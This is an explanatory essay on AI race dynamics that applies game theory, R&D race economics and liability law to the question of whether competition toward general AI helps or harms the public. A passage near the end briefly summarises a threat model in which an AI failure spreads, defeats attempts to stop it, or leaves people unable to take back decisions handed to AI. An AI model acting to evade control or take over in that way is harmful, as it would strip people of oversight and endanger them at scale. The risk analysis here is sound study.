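# Is a competitive race good or bad when the product is general AI?

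## Prisoner's dilemmas, races and who bears the consequences

In an AI race, rival companies or countries each try to reach some level of capability first. That level is usually general AI, which many papers call artificial general intelligence (AGI) and which could do most or all of the cognitive work people do. Economists tend to favor competition between companies because it lowers prices and speeds up invention. But many researchers on AI risk are critical of an AI race because a developer in a hurry has less time for safety work, and a bad enough failure would harm people far outside the company responsible.

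The two views came into conflict in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, CEO of the AI company Anthropic, called for pacing, which means developing AI more slowly than possible so that safety work can catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes the response. The heads of several other American AI firms backed the idea, and an open letter signed by over 1,300 computer scientists asked Washington to help other countries build the tools that pacing would need. Critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the incumbent firms and their profits. They have a point about the form of such an agreement, since leading firms that agree to slow down for safety are also, like a cartel, a few sellers agreeing to hold back their product. Whether the safety measure or the cartel matters more depends on the consequences for people outside the agreement.

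### The prisoner's dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, ran an experiment on the prisoner's dilemma in early 1950, and Albert Tucker later supplied the story that made it famous. In the version that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and invites each to confess. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but if both confess, both do worse than if both had kept quiet.

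Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If one defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets the temptation payoff, T, and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff, S. Two cooperators each get the reward, R, and two defectors each get the punishment, P. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. In the table below, player A's payoff comes first in each cell, and T, R, P and S are 5, 3, 1 and 0 dollars.

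| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 dollars by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 dollar by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Defecting is therefore A's dominant strategy, meaning it pays more whatever B does. The same holds for B, so both defect and get 1 dollar each, when they would have gotten 3 each if both had cooperated.

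Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own. A player who switches alone from mutual defection drops from 1 to 0, while in every other outcome at least one player would gain by switching. "Cooperate" here means cooperate with the other player. It doesn't imply moral approval, since the two suspects who keep quiet may well be guilty.

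The argument requires that the game be played once, without a binding agreement, and that all three inequalities hold. The players don't have to distrust each other, or even know each other's payoffs. The middle inequality, R > P, fails in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), where the payoffs in a single round are T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6, and "unsafe" development is the defecting move. Unsafe play is dominant, as in a prisoner's dilemma, but two unsafe players get 2 each and two safe players only 1, so both do better when both are unsafe. Game theorists call this a Deadlock.

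Risk turns that game into a dilemma. Over a whole race, two players who are always safe can expect 59 points each. Two who are always unsafe can each expect 68 points multiplied by the chance of escaping a private disaster that wipes out that player's winnings. Two unsafe players would therefore both have done better by being safe only if the risk of disaster is above about 13 percent. So whether rival developers are in a prisoner's dilemma depends partly on how large the danger is. If it is larger still, a player may prefer to be safe whenever the rival is safe, and the game becomes a stag hunt, in which cooperation can hold.

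### Players and outsiders

Most real contests also affect outsiders who have no move in them, such as buyers and the general public. *Not 'Just the two of us'* (Van der Iest, Dijkstra and Stokman, 2011) keeps the payoffs in the table above and adds a third person, who makes no choice but receives money according to what A and B do. In one version the outsider profits when the players defect, and in another when they cooperate.

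| Choices of A and B | Payoffs to A and B | Outsider who gains from defection | Outsider who gains from cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 0 | 5 |
| One defects | 5, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 5 | 0 |

Two selfish players would behave the same way in both versions because their own payoffs are the same. Mutual defection costs the pair 4 dollars in each. In the first version it also gives the outsider 5 dollars, so the total for all three people rises from 6 to 7 dollars. In the second it takes 5 dollars from the outsider, so the total falls from 11 to 2 dollars.

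Van der Iest and colleagues have real cases in mind for each. Companies in a price cartel agree to keep prices high, but each is tempted to undercut the rest, and customers gain when they do. Fishermen who share a fishing ground are similarly tempted to exceed their agreed quotas, but customers lose when the stock runs down. Avinash Dixit and Barry Nalebuff, writing for the online economics library Econlib, describe an arms race between superpowers as the same dilemma. It is hard to find bystanders, other than arms makers, who gain from a bigger arsenal the way shoppers gain from a price cut, and some bystanders would suffer if the two sides fought.

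A prisoner's dilemma therefore establishes only that an outcome is bad for the players, not that it is bad for the world. The textbook CORE Econ's *Unit 8 Supply and demand* draws the same lesson from a failed cartel, where the firms end up poorer but the outcome may be better once consumers' gains, which the game leaves out, are counted. Writers on AI sometimes move from "the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma" to "the labs ought to cooperate" without considering the effects on people outside the game, but the same reasoning would equally support a cartel.

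The size of the effect on the outsider matters as well as its direction. If the outsider in the first version had gained 3 dollars from mutual defection instead of 5, the total would have fallen from 6 to 5, and the players' failure to cooperate would have been a net loss even though the outsider gained from it. Adding up dollars is also a crude test, since it treats a dollar as worth the same to everybody.

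General AI is a hard case because competition can both help and harm the same outsiders. A disaster would also harm the people who get a cheaper service or an earlier medicine because developers competed. Knowing that the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma is not enough to tell which effect is larger.

### General AI and the reward for arriving first

Researchers roughly agree on what general AI is but disagree on where it begins. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), uses the term for AI that can replace human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, prefers a scale, described in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent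 chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. It begins with "minimal AGI", which handles the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Next comes full AGI, which covers the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories, and then superintelligence. A race to minimal AGI could end years before a race to superintelligence, so two authors who write about "the race to AGI" may have different endpoints in mind.

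A contest becomes a race when arriving earlier than rivals brings a larger reward. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models several AI labs competing for a commercial prize. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a given rival by a fixed factor, *e* raised to the power κ. Speed has no effect on who wins if κ is zero, while the first lab to arrive is almost certain to win if κ is very large. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a lead of one year multiplies the odds by about 2.5. A lab that far ahead of two level rivals wins with a probability of 55 percent, compared with one third if all three are level. If every lab arrived a month sooner, each would collect its earnings a month earlier, but its chance of winning the prize would stay the same because only differences in arrival dates affect the odds.

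Abraham and colleagues list influence over technical standards, access to new markets, geopolitical leverage and military advantage as reasons to expect a large first-mover advantage, meaning the extra reward for arriving first rather than second. They also cite estimates that AI could be worth as much as $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion a year worldwide. But those figures cover the total benefit, while the incentive to race depends on the gap between first and second place, which could be small even if both places were very valuable.

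A better reason to expect a large gap is that AI systems help with AI research, so progress may speed up as the systems improve. In Gan's scenario, labs at full speed need 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They spend about 15 of those months on the first half of the capability scale and 3 on the second. A rival following the same path three months behind would be only halfway up the scale when the leader finished. These numbers are assumed, but they show how a lead of a few months could produce a large gap in capability.

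Winning the race may be worth less than it seems. Followers can copy the leader, and Abraham and colleagues concede that a second-mover advantage is plausible and would change their game. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that supporters of racing may overestimate its benefits, and that racing makes the opponent more likely to race too. But developers act on the reward they expect, so they can race hard even if the actual reward turns out to be small.

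### Externalities and shared hazard

An externality is a gain or loss that a choice causes for others and that the chooser does not take into account. AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics* gives the example of a company that could switch to a less dangerous but more expensive pesticide. If it does, customers may go to a competitor that still uses the cheaper one, and the switch leaves nobody better off. Katja Grace and the page's other contributors add a caution, which also applies to AI, that they know of no case where this kind of competitive pressure has caused harm on a scale that threatens humanity.

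A shared hazard is the risk of a disaster that any one developer could trigger and that would harm all developers and outsiders. At least some people inside the industry believe AI poses one, though their fears don't show how large the danger is. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control over AI that improves itself without constraint, as Giella reported in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (2026).

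Unlike in the pesticide case, a developer that creates a shared hazard is harmed along with everyone else. Self-interest therefore makes developers somewhat cautious, but not cautious enough. When one of Gan's three labs speeds up, the added risk threatens all three, but that lab weighs only its own potential loss. A common rule limiting every developer's speed would lead the labs to weigh the loss to all of them.

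Gan points out that even the best common rule for the labs is not the best for society, because the labs' payoffs leave out both the benefits to consumers and the losses outside the industry. The labs' ideal pace could be too fast for the public, because the labs ignore the lives at risk, or too slow, because they also ignore what customers would gain from having the technology sooner. Fudenberg and Koh simplify in a similar way, since the only effect of a disaster on the two firms in their model is to end their profits. They note that firms that took some account of wider losses would find it easier to sustain pacing.

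Models also differ in whom they treat as players and whom as outsiders. Abraham and colleagues have two countries as players, such as the United States and China, and include their citizens' gains and losses in the national payoff. In Gan's model, the players are companies and every citizen is an outsider. A proof that both players would gain by slowing down therefore accounts for effects on the two countries' citizens in the first model but not in Gan's, and in neither does it cover people in a third country that has no leading developer.

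### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Theorists can prove that a conclusion follows from stated assumptions and identify which assumption it depends on. Fudenberg and Koh, for example, prove that all-out racing stops being an equilibrium in their game once the risk of disaster is high enough, but no proof can establish how high the risk from real AI systems is.

In Gan's calibrated version of such a model, racing labs finish in 18 months, and a common rule would stretch that to 69. But Gan took the 18 months, along with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then assumed that racing labs put half their computing power into capability research, and chose κ to produce that share in the model. The result therefore cannot be evidence that real labs race so hard, and Gan presents the numbers as a scenario, not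 as estimates. Such a calculation can still show how much the answer changes when an input changes.

Experiments provide observed behaviour, which calculations lack. A researcher can change one feature of a game, hold the rest fixed and see whether people play differently, so experiments are the best evidence on cause and effect. Their weakness is that these games are far removed from the decisions made in a boardroom. For example, the 176 students in the first study by van der Iest and colleagues could earn at most 5 dollars each.

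Field data from other industries involve real money and real accidents, so they can show whether companies under competitive pressure have cut back on care, though many other things usually change along with competition. Most industries also learned from a long run of accidents that each harmed a limited number of people, which might not be possible with a shared hazard on the scale that worries AI researchers.

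The conduct of AI companies is the most direct evidence, but in some ways the hardest to interpret. Promises are easy to make, firms keep their most capable systems private for a time, and nobody can observe how the same companies would have behaved without rivals. A few years without a catastrophe also can't settle how dangerous the race is, because that record is consistent with both a negligible risk and a risk of several percent a year.

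## Economic theory: why rivalry over ordinary products usually helps the public

A price war is a prisoner's dilemma for the companies, but it benefits their customers. Suppose two sellers, A and B, make identical products at a cost of 4 dollars each. One hundred buyers would each pay up to 10 dollars for one, and another 40 would pay up to 9. Each seller can charge either 10 or 8 dollars. Buyers go to the cheaper seller, or split evenly if the prices are the same. The table gives the sellers' profits in dollars, with A's first.

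| | B charges 10 | B charges 8 |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges 10** | 300, 300 | 0, 560 |
| **A charges 8** | 560, 0 | 280, 280 |

If both sellers charge 10 dollars, each sells to 50 buyers and makes 6 dollars per sale. If both charge 8, the other 40 buyers also buy, and each seller makes 4 dollars on each of 70 sales. A seller who charges 8 while the other charges 10 gets all 140 buyers. Charging 8 is therefore the dominant strategy for both, and together they earn 40 dollars less than if they had both charged 10.

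The buyers gain 240 dollars, because the first hundred save 2 dollars each and the other 40 each pay 8 dollars for something they value at 9. Total welfare, the sum of everyone's gains and losses, rises by 200 dollars. All of that comes from the 40 extra sales, each of which gives somebody a product worth 9 dollars that costs 4 to make. The first hundred buyers' savings add nothing to the total because the sellers lose the same amount.

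The example is simpler than a real market because it allows only two prices. A cartel that could set any price would charge 9 dollars, sell to all 140 buyers and earn 700 dollars. A price war would then only move money from sellers to buyers. But real buyers differ much more in what they will pay, so a seller without competitors usually makes the most money at a price that some of them won't pay. Competition lowers the price so that those people can buy too.

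Harm to outsiders can reverse the result. If making each unit causes 6 dollars' worth of pollution, the 40 extra sales cause 240 dollars of harm, and the price war leaves society 40 dollars worse off. Because the pollution is an externality, sellers still cut their prices and buyers still buy more. Society breaks even when the harm is 5 dollars per unit, the gap between what the extra buyers would pay and what the product costs to make.

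### How rivals speed each other up

Over the long run, new products and methods matter more than price cuts. Income per person in the United States is 25 times what it was in the 1820s (Jones and Summers 2020, *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*). Most economists credit research with a large part of this growth, so competition's effect on research could easily outweigh its effect on prices.

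Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, modeled invention as a contest among identical firms. Each firm makes one investment, *x*, at the start. That buys it a constant yearly chance, *h*, of completing the invention, and the chance is higher if it invests more. The first firm to finish takes the whole prize and the others get nothing. Let *W* be the value of the prize on the day of the invention, *a* the combined yearly chance of all the firm's rivals, and *r* the yearly rate at which it discounts future money. Its expected profit is then:

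*W* × *h* / (*a* + *h* + *r*) − *x*

More rivals make *a* larger, which lowers the firm's expected winnings, but they also give the industry more chances to succeed each year. With *n* firms, the combined chance is *n* × *h*, and the expected wait for the invention is 1/(*n* × *h*) years.

For example, suppose the prize is 90 million dollars, the discount rate is 5 percent, 10 million dollars buys a 10 percent chance of success each year, and doubling the chance costs four times as much. If each firm picks its most profitable investment, given what the others invest, the results are as follows.

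| Number of firms | Investment per firm | Total investment | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.0 million | $10.0 million | 10.0 years |
| 2 | $10.8 million | $21.7 million | 4.8 years |
| 3 | $9.1 million | $27.4 million | 3.5 years |

When a third firm joins the race, the other two spend less because each is less likely to win, but the invention still arrives sooner. Loury proved that both effects hold whenever at least two firms are competing. The proof also assumes that a small increase in one firm's research causes only a small drop in everyone else's.

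In Loury's model, firms pay all their research costs in advance, but most real research costs are running costs, such as salaries, which stop when somebody wins. Lee and Wilde (1980) replied to Loury in *Market Structure And Innovation* with a model in which each firm pays a fixed cost at the start and then a steady amount until one firm succeeds. In this version, adding rivals makes every firm spend at a higher rate.

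A firm that wins today collects the prize but gives up the chance to win it later. That chance is valuable to a monopolist, because nobody can beat it to the prize, so it has less to gain from hurrying. The chance is worth little to a firm with ten rivals, because one of them will probably win soon. A firm's incentive to spend on winning sooner depends on the difference between the prize and the value of staying in the contest, and each new rival widens that difference.

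Two economic models differ on whether each firm tries harder when it has more competitors, and the answer depends on when firms pay for their research. In both models, having more competitors brings the invention sooner.

### When a race costs too much

Faster development isn't always better, even for a harmless invention. If the two firms in the table could make a binding agreement, they would maximize their combined expected profit by investing $4.5 million each and waiting an expected 7.5 years. They would expect to earn $56.6 million together, compared with $50.9 million when they race.

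Firms in a race overspend because of business stealing, the part of one firm's gain that is only a rival's loss. When a firm speeds up, it creates value by bringing the invention forward, but it also takes some of its rival's chance of winning, which creates no value. The firm counts both as gains. Firms also duplicate each other's work, since two laboratories pay for research that produces one invention.

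Loury also found waste because too many firms enter. New firms keep joining as long as they expect a profit, and each ignores the profit it takes from firms already there. If research has diminishing returns from the first dollar, as in the example, some expected profit always remains and the number of entrants has no limit. Under Lee and Wilde's change to the costs, firms still invest too much for any given number of competitors, and too many still enter.

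Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, reached a similar result while also letting firms choose how risky to make their research. Competition in research raises the level of innovation, possibly beyond what is best for society. Research may be too fast yet not risky enough, where risk means the chance that a project produces nothing, not the chance that it hurts someone.

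In these models, no firm can be ahead, because past research has no effect on a firm's current chance of success. A laboratory that has worked on a problem for ten years is no closer to solving it than one that opened this morning. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), objected that such a contest isn't really a race, and built models in which experience improves a firm's chance of success.

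In the simplest of them, research would be profitable for one firm but not for two that both continued to the end. One firm starts slightly earlier, so it always has more experience. If both kept going, the leader would be the first to reach the point where continuing was worthwhile even against a rival. It would never quit after that, so the follower would have to. The follower can work this out in advance, so it drops out at the start. Even an arbitrarily small lead therefore creates a monopoly.

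Competition returns if the follower can leapfrog the leader. In a two-stage version of the race, a follower can get lucky and finish the preliminary stage first, which may then force the original leader out. A delay in finding out what rivals are doing has a similar effect, because the follower can catch up before the leader responds. To stay in the race, a follower needs a chance of becoming the favorite, and even a good chance of winning isn't enough without it.

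Experience can even lead a firm to slow down. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of research on competition and innovation, describes simulations by Ulrich Doraszelski in which the leader relies on its accumulated knowledge and cuts its spending, while the follower works harder to catch up. So adding a competitor usually speeds up invention, but one that starts too far behind to catch up may have no effect.

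### Why companies still do too little research

The overspending in the two-firm example depends on the assumption that the invention is worth no more to society than to the winner, which is rarely true. Buyers usually pay less for a new product than they would be willing to, and other inventors learn from it. Economists call these benefits to people other than the inventor spillovers.

In Loury's model, a fixed number of racing firms invest exactly the right amount when the invention's value to society is 1 + *a*/*r* times the prize. For the two firms above, that is 3.1 times the prize, or about 277 million dollars. If the invention is worth more than that to society, even racing firms do too little research. With three firms the multiple rises to 4.8, because each firm's research reduces the expected winnings of two rivals instead of one.

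In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, Nordhaus (2004) gives a central estimate that innovators at first keep about 7 percent of the value of their innovations. If a new method lowers the cost of a product from 100 dollars to 90, the price would fall to 90.70 dollars, leaving the inventor 70 cents of the saving and the buyer 9.30 dollars. The inventor's share then shrinks by about 20 percent a year as patents expire and competitors copy the method or improve on it.

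From those two figures, Nordhaus concluded that innovators captured about 2.2 percent of the total value of innovation in the American economy outside farming between 1948 and 2001. Other versions of the calculation gave 1.3 to 3.3 percent. Almost all of the rest went to consumers through lower prices.

Nordhaus counted only profits above a normal return on investment, while the prize in Loury's model also has to cover the cost of the research, so Nordhaus's result doesn't mean that society's gain is 45 times the prize in a patent race. He also assumed the 20 percent rate of decay, based on studies of patent renewals, because the data couldn't separate it from the inventor's initial share. Averages hide large differences between industries. Drug companies appear to keep a substantial part of the value of their products, whereas farmers and the makers of farm equipment have kept little of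 the gains from rapid progress in farming.

Innovators' small share of the benefits also doesn't prove that there is too little research, since firms might still waste money fighting over that share. Jones and Williams (1998), in *Measuring the Social Return to R&D*, therefore estimated the return to society. In their thought experiment, a country consumes slightly less this year and spends the money on research. Next year it does slightly less research than planned, so that its stock of knowledge returns to the original path, and it consumes the proceeds. The social return is the extra consumption it gets for each dollar of consumption it gave up. This includes the direct increase in output and any effect of the new knowledge on later research.

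Earlier studies had estimated the social return to research by comparing productivity growth across firms or industries that spent different amounts on it. Jones and Williams proved that, in their growth model, such estimates are a lower bound on the true social return. The estimates they collected averaged about 28 percent a year when covering only an industry's own research, and close to 100 percent when including the benefits to other industries that used its products.

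In the 1997 working paper version, Jones and Williams compared a cautious estimate of the social return on research, 30 percent, with a private return on capital of 7 percent. The main part of the social return is inversely proportional to the share of income a country spends on research, so spending would have to be more than four times its actual level to bring the return down to 7 percent. The published version gives a more cautious range, in which the best level is at least two to four times actual spending. Both estimates cover applied research by companies, not basic science.

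Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, checked the result another way, by building a model of the economy in which two forces lead to too little research and two lead to too much. Inventors can't capture everything that buyers gain, and later researchers build on their ideas without paying. But laboratories also duplicate each other's work, and the inventor of a replacement product takes over profits that used to go to the old one. When they set the size of each force to fit the available data, research usually came out too low, mainly because inventors don't capture all of the buyers' gains. It came out too high only when duplication was extremely strong and interest rates were very high.

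In *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (2013), Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen separated the effects of spillovers and business stealing among American companies. Two companies can work on similar technology without selling to the same customers, as when a computer maker and a medical equipment firm both study imaging. One's research should then help the other. If they sell similar products but use different technology, one's research should mostly hurt the other. Bloom and colleagues measured how close companies were in technology and in products, and found that spillovers were the larger effect. They estimated the social return to research at 55 percent and the private return at 21 percent.

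Older estimates could overstate how productive research is if industries with the best technical opportunities both do more research and grow faster. Bloom and colleagues addressed this problem by using changes in tax incentives, which alter research spending for reasons that have little to do with technical opportunity.

The exact return is uncertain, but these methods all suggest that private companies do too little research, and only a large error would overturn that conclusion. For ordinary inventions, the extra speed from competition is therefore usually welcome despite some waste. However, the estimates are based on gains in output and productivity, so they would miss a harm that never appeared in those statistics or hadn't happened yet.

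### Does a monopolist invent more?

More research is desirable, but economists have disagreed about whether more competition is the best way to get it. Joseph Schumpeter argued in the 1940s that large firms with market power are better suited to research than the small firms of textbook competition, because they have steadier finances and can keep more of the gains from their inventions. Kenneth Arrow replied in 1962 that a monopolist has less reason to invent, because an invention would replace profits it already earns.

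Suppose a monopolist earns $300 million a year, and a new method that makes the old one obsolete would earn its owner $500 million. The monopolist gains only $200 million by inventing it, while a newcomer with no profits to lose gains the full $500 million. Gilbert stresses that Arrow's argument assumes the inventor can stop others from copying. If anyone can copy it, competition soon removes the reward, and the large firm Schumpeter described may be the only one that finds the research worthwhile.

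A monopolist may also invent in order to keep newcomers out. Suppose a smaller improvement would raise the monopolist's profit to 400 million dollars if it got the patent, but would leave it and a newcomer with 150 million each if the newcomer got it. The patent is then worth 250 million to the monopolist and 150 million to the newcomer. If the bigger spender is sure to win, the monopolist will outspend the newcomer and remain a monopolist. But when success is uncertain and the invention would make the old product obsolete, Arrow's effect is stronger and the newcomer invests more.

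Gilbert reviewed the evidence and found limited support for Schumpeter. Large firms seem to profit more from better production methods because they can apply the savings to more output. But Gilbert found little evidence that monopoly encourages new products, and some evidence that competition does. Many of the studies had ignored differences that matter in theory, such as whether an inventor could prevent copying.

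Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, proposed that both men could be right at different levels of competition. Using data on British companies, they found that innovation was highest when competition was moderate and lower at either extreme, a pattern known as the inverted U. Evenly matched companies have little reason to pull ahead when competition is weak, but more reason as it grows, because a lead lets them escape it. In an industry with a clear leader, though, strong competition reduces what the others can earn by catching up, so they may stop trying.

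Aamir Hashmi (2013), in *Competition and Innovation: The Inverted-U Relationship Revisited*, repeated the analysis for American manufacturers and found slightly less innovation where competition was stronger, rather than an inverted U. The inverted U is probably more useful as a warning that more competition doesn't always mean more innovation than as a guide to the right number of competitors. The case for competition doesn't depend on that pattern, since buyers gain from lower prices either way.

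### Five conditions for the defense of competition

The economic case for competition is strong for phones, software and most medicines. It depends on five conditions, which economists often leave unstated because ordinary products roughly meet them.

1. The people who could be harmed are buyers who can judge the product and leave. Sellers in the price war compete for customers, so a customer who notices a bad product can punish its maker by going elsewhere. A bystander has no purchase to withhold. A buyer who can't see that a product is dangerous is hardly better off, because the seller who skips the safety work can charge less and win the sale.

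2. The harm is bounded and people can correct mistakes. A product that fails usually hurts a limited number of people, after which its maker fixes it or goes out of business and other companies learn from the failure. High average returns to research are reassuring only if society survives the bad projects to enjoy the good ones. The early patent-race models contain no shared hazard, a difference that Fudenberg and Koh point out between that work and their own.

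3. Courts or regulators can make a firm pay for the harm it does. In the pollution example, a charge of 6 dollars per unit would raise each seller's cost from 4 dollars to 10, and neither would sell at 8. But a company worth 1 billion dollars can't pay for a 10 billion dollar accident. It has a financial reason to prevent only the part it could pay for, and the threat of a lawsuit is no use at all if nobody is left to sue.

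4. Society gains more from speed than the firm does. A firm's gain from moving faster includes business taken from its rivals, so the benefits to everyone else have to be large enough to make up for that. With ordinary inventions they usually are. If moving faster also makes an accident more likely, the benefits have to be larger still.

5. Other firms can later challenge the winner. Nordhaus's low figure for innovators' profits depends on competitors who copy and improve on each invention until its price falls. If the first winner could keep every later rival out, buyers might get the invention early and then pay a monopoly price for it indefinitely.

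## Which parts of that theory hold for general AI and which fail

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield gave the first full account of why the pressures that keep companies careful in other industries might be weaker in AI. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. Companies normally have three outside reasons to make a product safe: customers will pay more for it, courts can make a careless firm compensate its victims, and regulators can set minimum standards. Drug companies, like AI companies, gain from reaching the market first, yet they generally don't race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that these pressures are stronger in established industries.

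They expected all three to be weaker in AI. Buyers, regulators and even developers have trouble measuring the risks, many of the victims would be third parties, and good rules for the technology are hard to write. AI could also advance too suddenly for customers or courts to respond. Later papers have analyzed several of these points in detail, and some of their results favor competition.

### Customers and bystanders

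The defense of competition assumes that the people at risk are buyers who can judge the product and leave. Many AI products nearly meet this condition. A company that buys a coding assistant will notice if it keeps breaking the company's software, and can switch to a rival product. Sellers then have to compete on reliability as well as price, which benefits buyers.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reviewed economic research on accidents and concluded that market pressure protects customers more than it protects third parties. In some economic models, sellers of very similar products compete so hard on safety that they spend more on it than it is worth. But buyers have to be able to tell which products are safer. Askell and colleagues compare AI to aviation software, whose safety consumers can't evaluate, and note that even specialists struggle to explain what a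 neural network does. A firm's reputation can partly make up for missing information, though the research Trout reviewed suggests that reputation works less well as competition increases.

As an example of harm to bystanders, Askell and colleagues describe software that predicts whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. If its predictions are biased, defendants are the most likely to suffer, even though they didn't buy the software.

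The price war from the previous section shows how much this can matter. Suppose the product still costs 4 dollars to make, but cutting the price from 10 dollars to 8 means skipping a safety test. If one or both sellers skip it, there is a 1 percent chance of an accident that costs outsiders 30,000 dollars. The table gives the expected effect of the price war on each group, in dollars.

| | Sellers keep the test | Sellers skip the test |
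|---|---|---|
| **Sellers** | −40 | −40 |
| **Buyers** | +240 | +240 |
| **Outsiders** | 0 | −300 |
| **Total** | +200 | −100 |

The sellers are in the same prisoner's dilemma, and charging 8 dollars is still the dominant strategy unless they have to pay for the accident. But the price war now brings society an expected loss of 100 dollars instead of a gain of 200. There is no accident in 99 price wars out of 100, so anyone looking back on one of those would see only cheaper goods. Society breaks even when the chance of an accident is two-thirds of 1 percent, and neither the sellers nor the buyers have a financial reason to find out whether the true chance is higher or lower.

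### Mistakes that people can't correct

Competition works partly by trial and error, so it matters how bad the errors can get. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) cites a database of more than 1,000 incidents in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, including crashes of self-driving cars, biased decisions about loans and jobs, and leaks of private information. Such failures can ruin lives, but the damage stays contained, and victims can sue. Lawsuits over AI are multiplying, according to Econofact (2026), although it is often unclear who should pay. So for most AI now on sale, correction by trial and error is at least possible.

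Grey and Segerie distinguish these cases from catastrophes, which affect roughly a tenth of the world's population but allow eventual recovery, and from existential disasters, which allow none. Nobody could learn from a mistake that caused an existential disaster.

In a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts, the median respondent put the chance that AI causes an extinction-level event at 5 percent, and a tenth of them put it at 25 percent or more. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites these figures as a warning. They show that worry about an unrecoverable mistake is common among people who know the technology, but they are opinions about something that has never happened.

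*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) sets a stricter standard for evidence. For a failure to lead to an existential disaster through a catastrophe, it has to have serious effects in the real world, spread widely, and defeat attempts to stop it and then to recover from it. Each step needs its own argument. Even a global disaster wouldn't automatically kill everyone, since people live in many places and can adapt. The paper also describes a slower route, in which people hand over more and more decisions to AI until they have no realistic way to take them back.

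So this condition fails for a system that could cause harm nobody can contain, and we can't tell from the mistakes of today's models how close developers are to building one. Correction also takes time, so if developers release a much more capable system before anyone has understood how the last one failed, the lessons from even recoverable mistakes may come too late.

### Companies that can't pay for the damage

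A company that can't pay in full for the harm it causes is judgment-proof. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes how this affects how much care such a company takes.

In Shavell's model, a company chooses an amount of care, *x*, measured by what it costs. More care means a lower chance of an accident, *p*(*x*). If the company would have to pay for all the harm, *L*, and cares only about its average profit, it chooses the *x* that makes this total as small as possible:

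*x* + *p*(*x*) × *L*

If its assets, *y*, are less than *L*, it minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*) × *y* instead. It therefore takes less care than it should, and if its assets are small enough, it takes none.

Suppose the company in the earlier example, which is worth 1 billion dollars and could cause a 10 billion dollar accident, can spend 5 million on a safety measure that lowers the chance of that accident from 1 percent to 0.9 percent. The measure prevents 10 million dollars of expected harm, so it is worth the money. But it reduces the company's own expected loss by only 1 million, so the company does better without it.

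That calculation assumes strict liability, which makes a company pay for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it was careless. If the court considers the measure part of reasonable care, a company can avoid an expected penalty of 10 million dollars by spending 5 million on the measure, so it will buy it. Shavell proved that negligence rules generally have this advantage, although they too fail when a company has very little to lose.

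A negligence rule works only if courts know what reasonable care is, and they have little experience with general-purpose AI. The rule also doesn't make a company pay for harm that happens despite reasonable care, so the company may go ahead with a project whose remaining danger outweighs its benefits.

Liability can also change the game between rivals. Suppose the sellers in the price war had to compensate outsiders in full. A seller that cut its price alone would expect to make 260 dollars (560 minus 300 in expected damages), less than the 300 it makes if both keep the higher price and the test. The game then becomes a stag hunt, in which each seller holds back if it expects the other to. But a seller with only 1,000 dollars to lose faces an expected penalty of 10 dollars, so the prisoner's dilemma returns. The seller would need to have at least 26,000 dollars to lose before liability removed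 the temptation to undercut a careful rival.

Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, tested whether AI companies are judgment-proof in practice by comparing their finances with a liability of 20 billion dollars, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft each had assets in the hundreds of billions and could almost certainly pay. Many of the start-ups plausibly couldn't, although Trout used figures from mid-2025 and the start-ups' finances have changed quickly since.

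Trout was surprised to conclude that a lack of assets isn't the industry's main problem. Trout doubted that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash to cover accidents. This intuition is reasonable, because people who think they are competing for control of an enormous market may pay little attention to a distant lawsuit.

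The answer depends heavily on the size of the accident. Friedman cites estimates of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the coronavirus pandemic's cost to the United States. No AI company could pay for a disaster on the scale of the pandemic. Small companies can be unable to pay for much smaller harms. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes start-ups that sell automated legal help to thousands of people at once, so one systematic error could cost far more than the company owns. Many of them also limit their liability in their terms of service.

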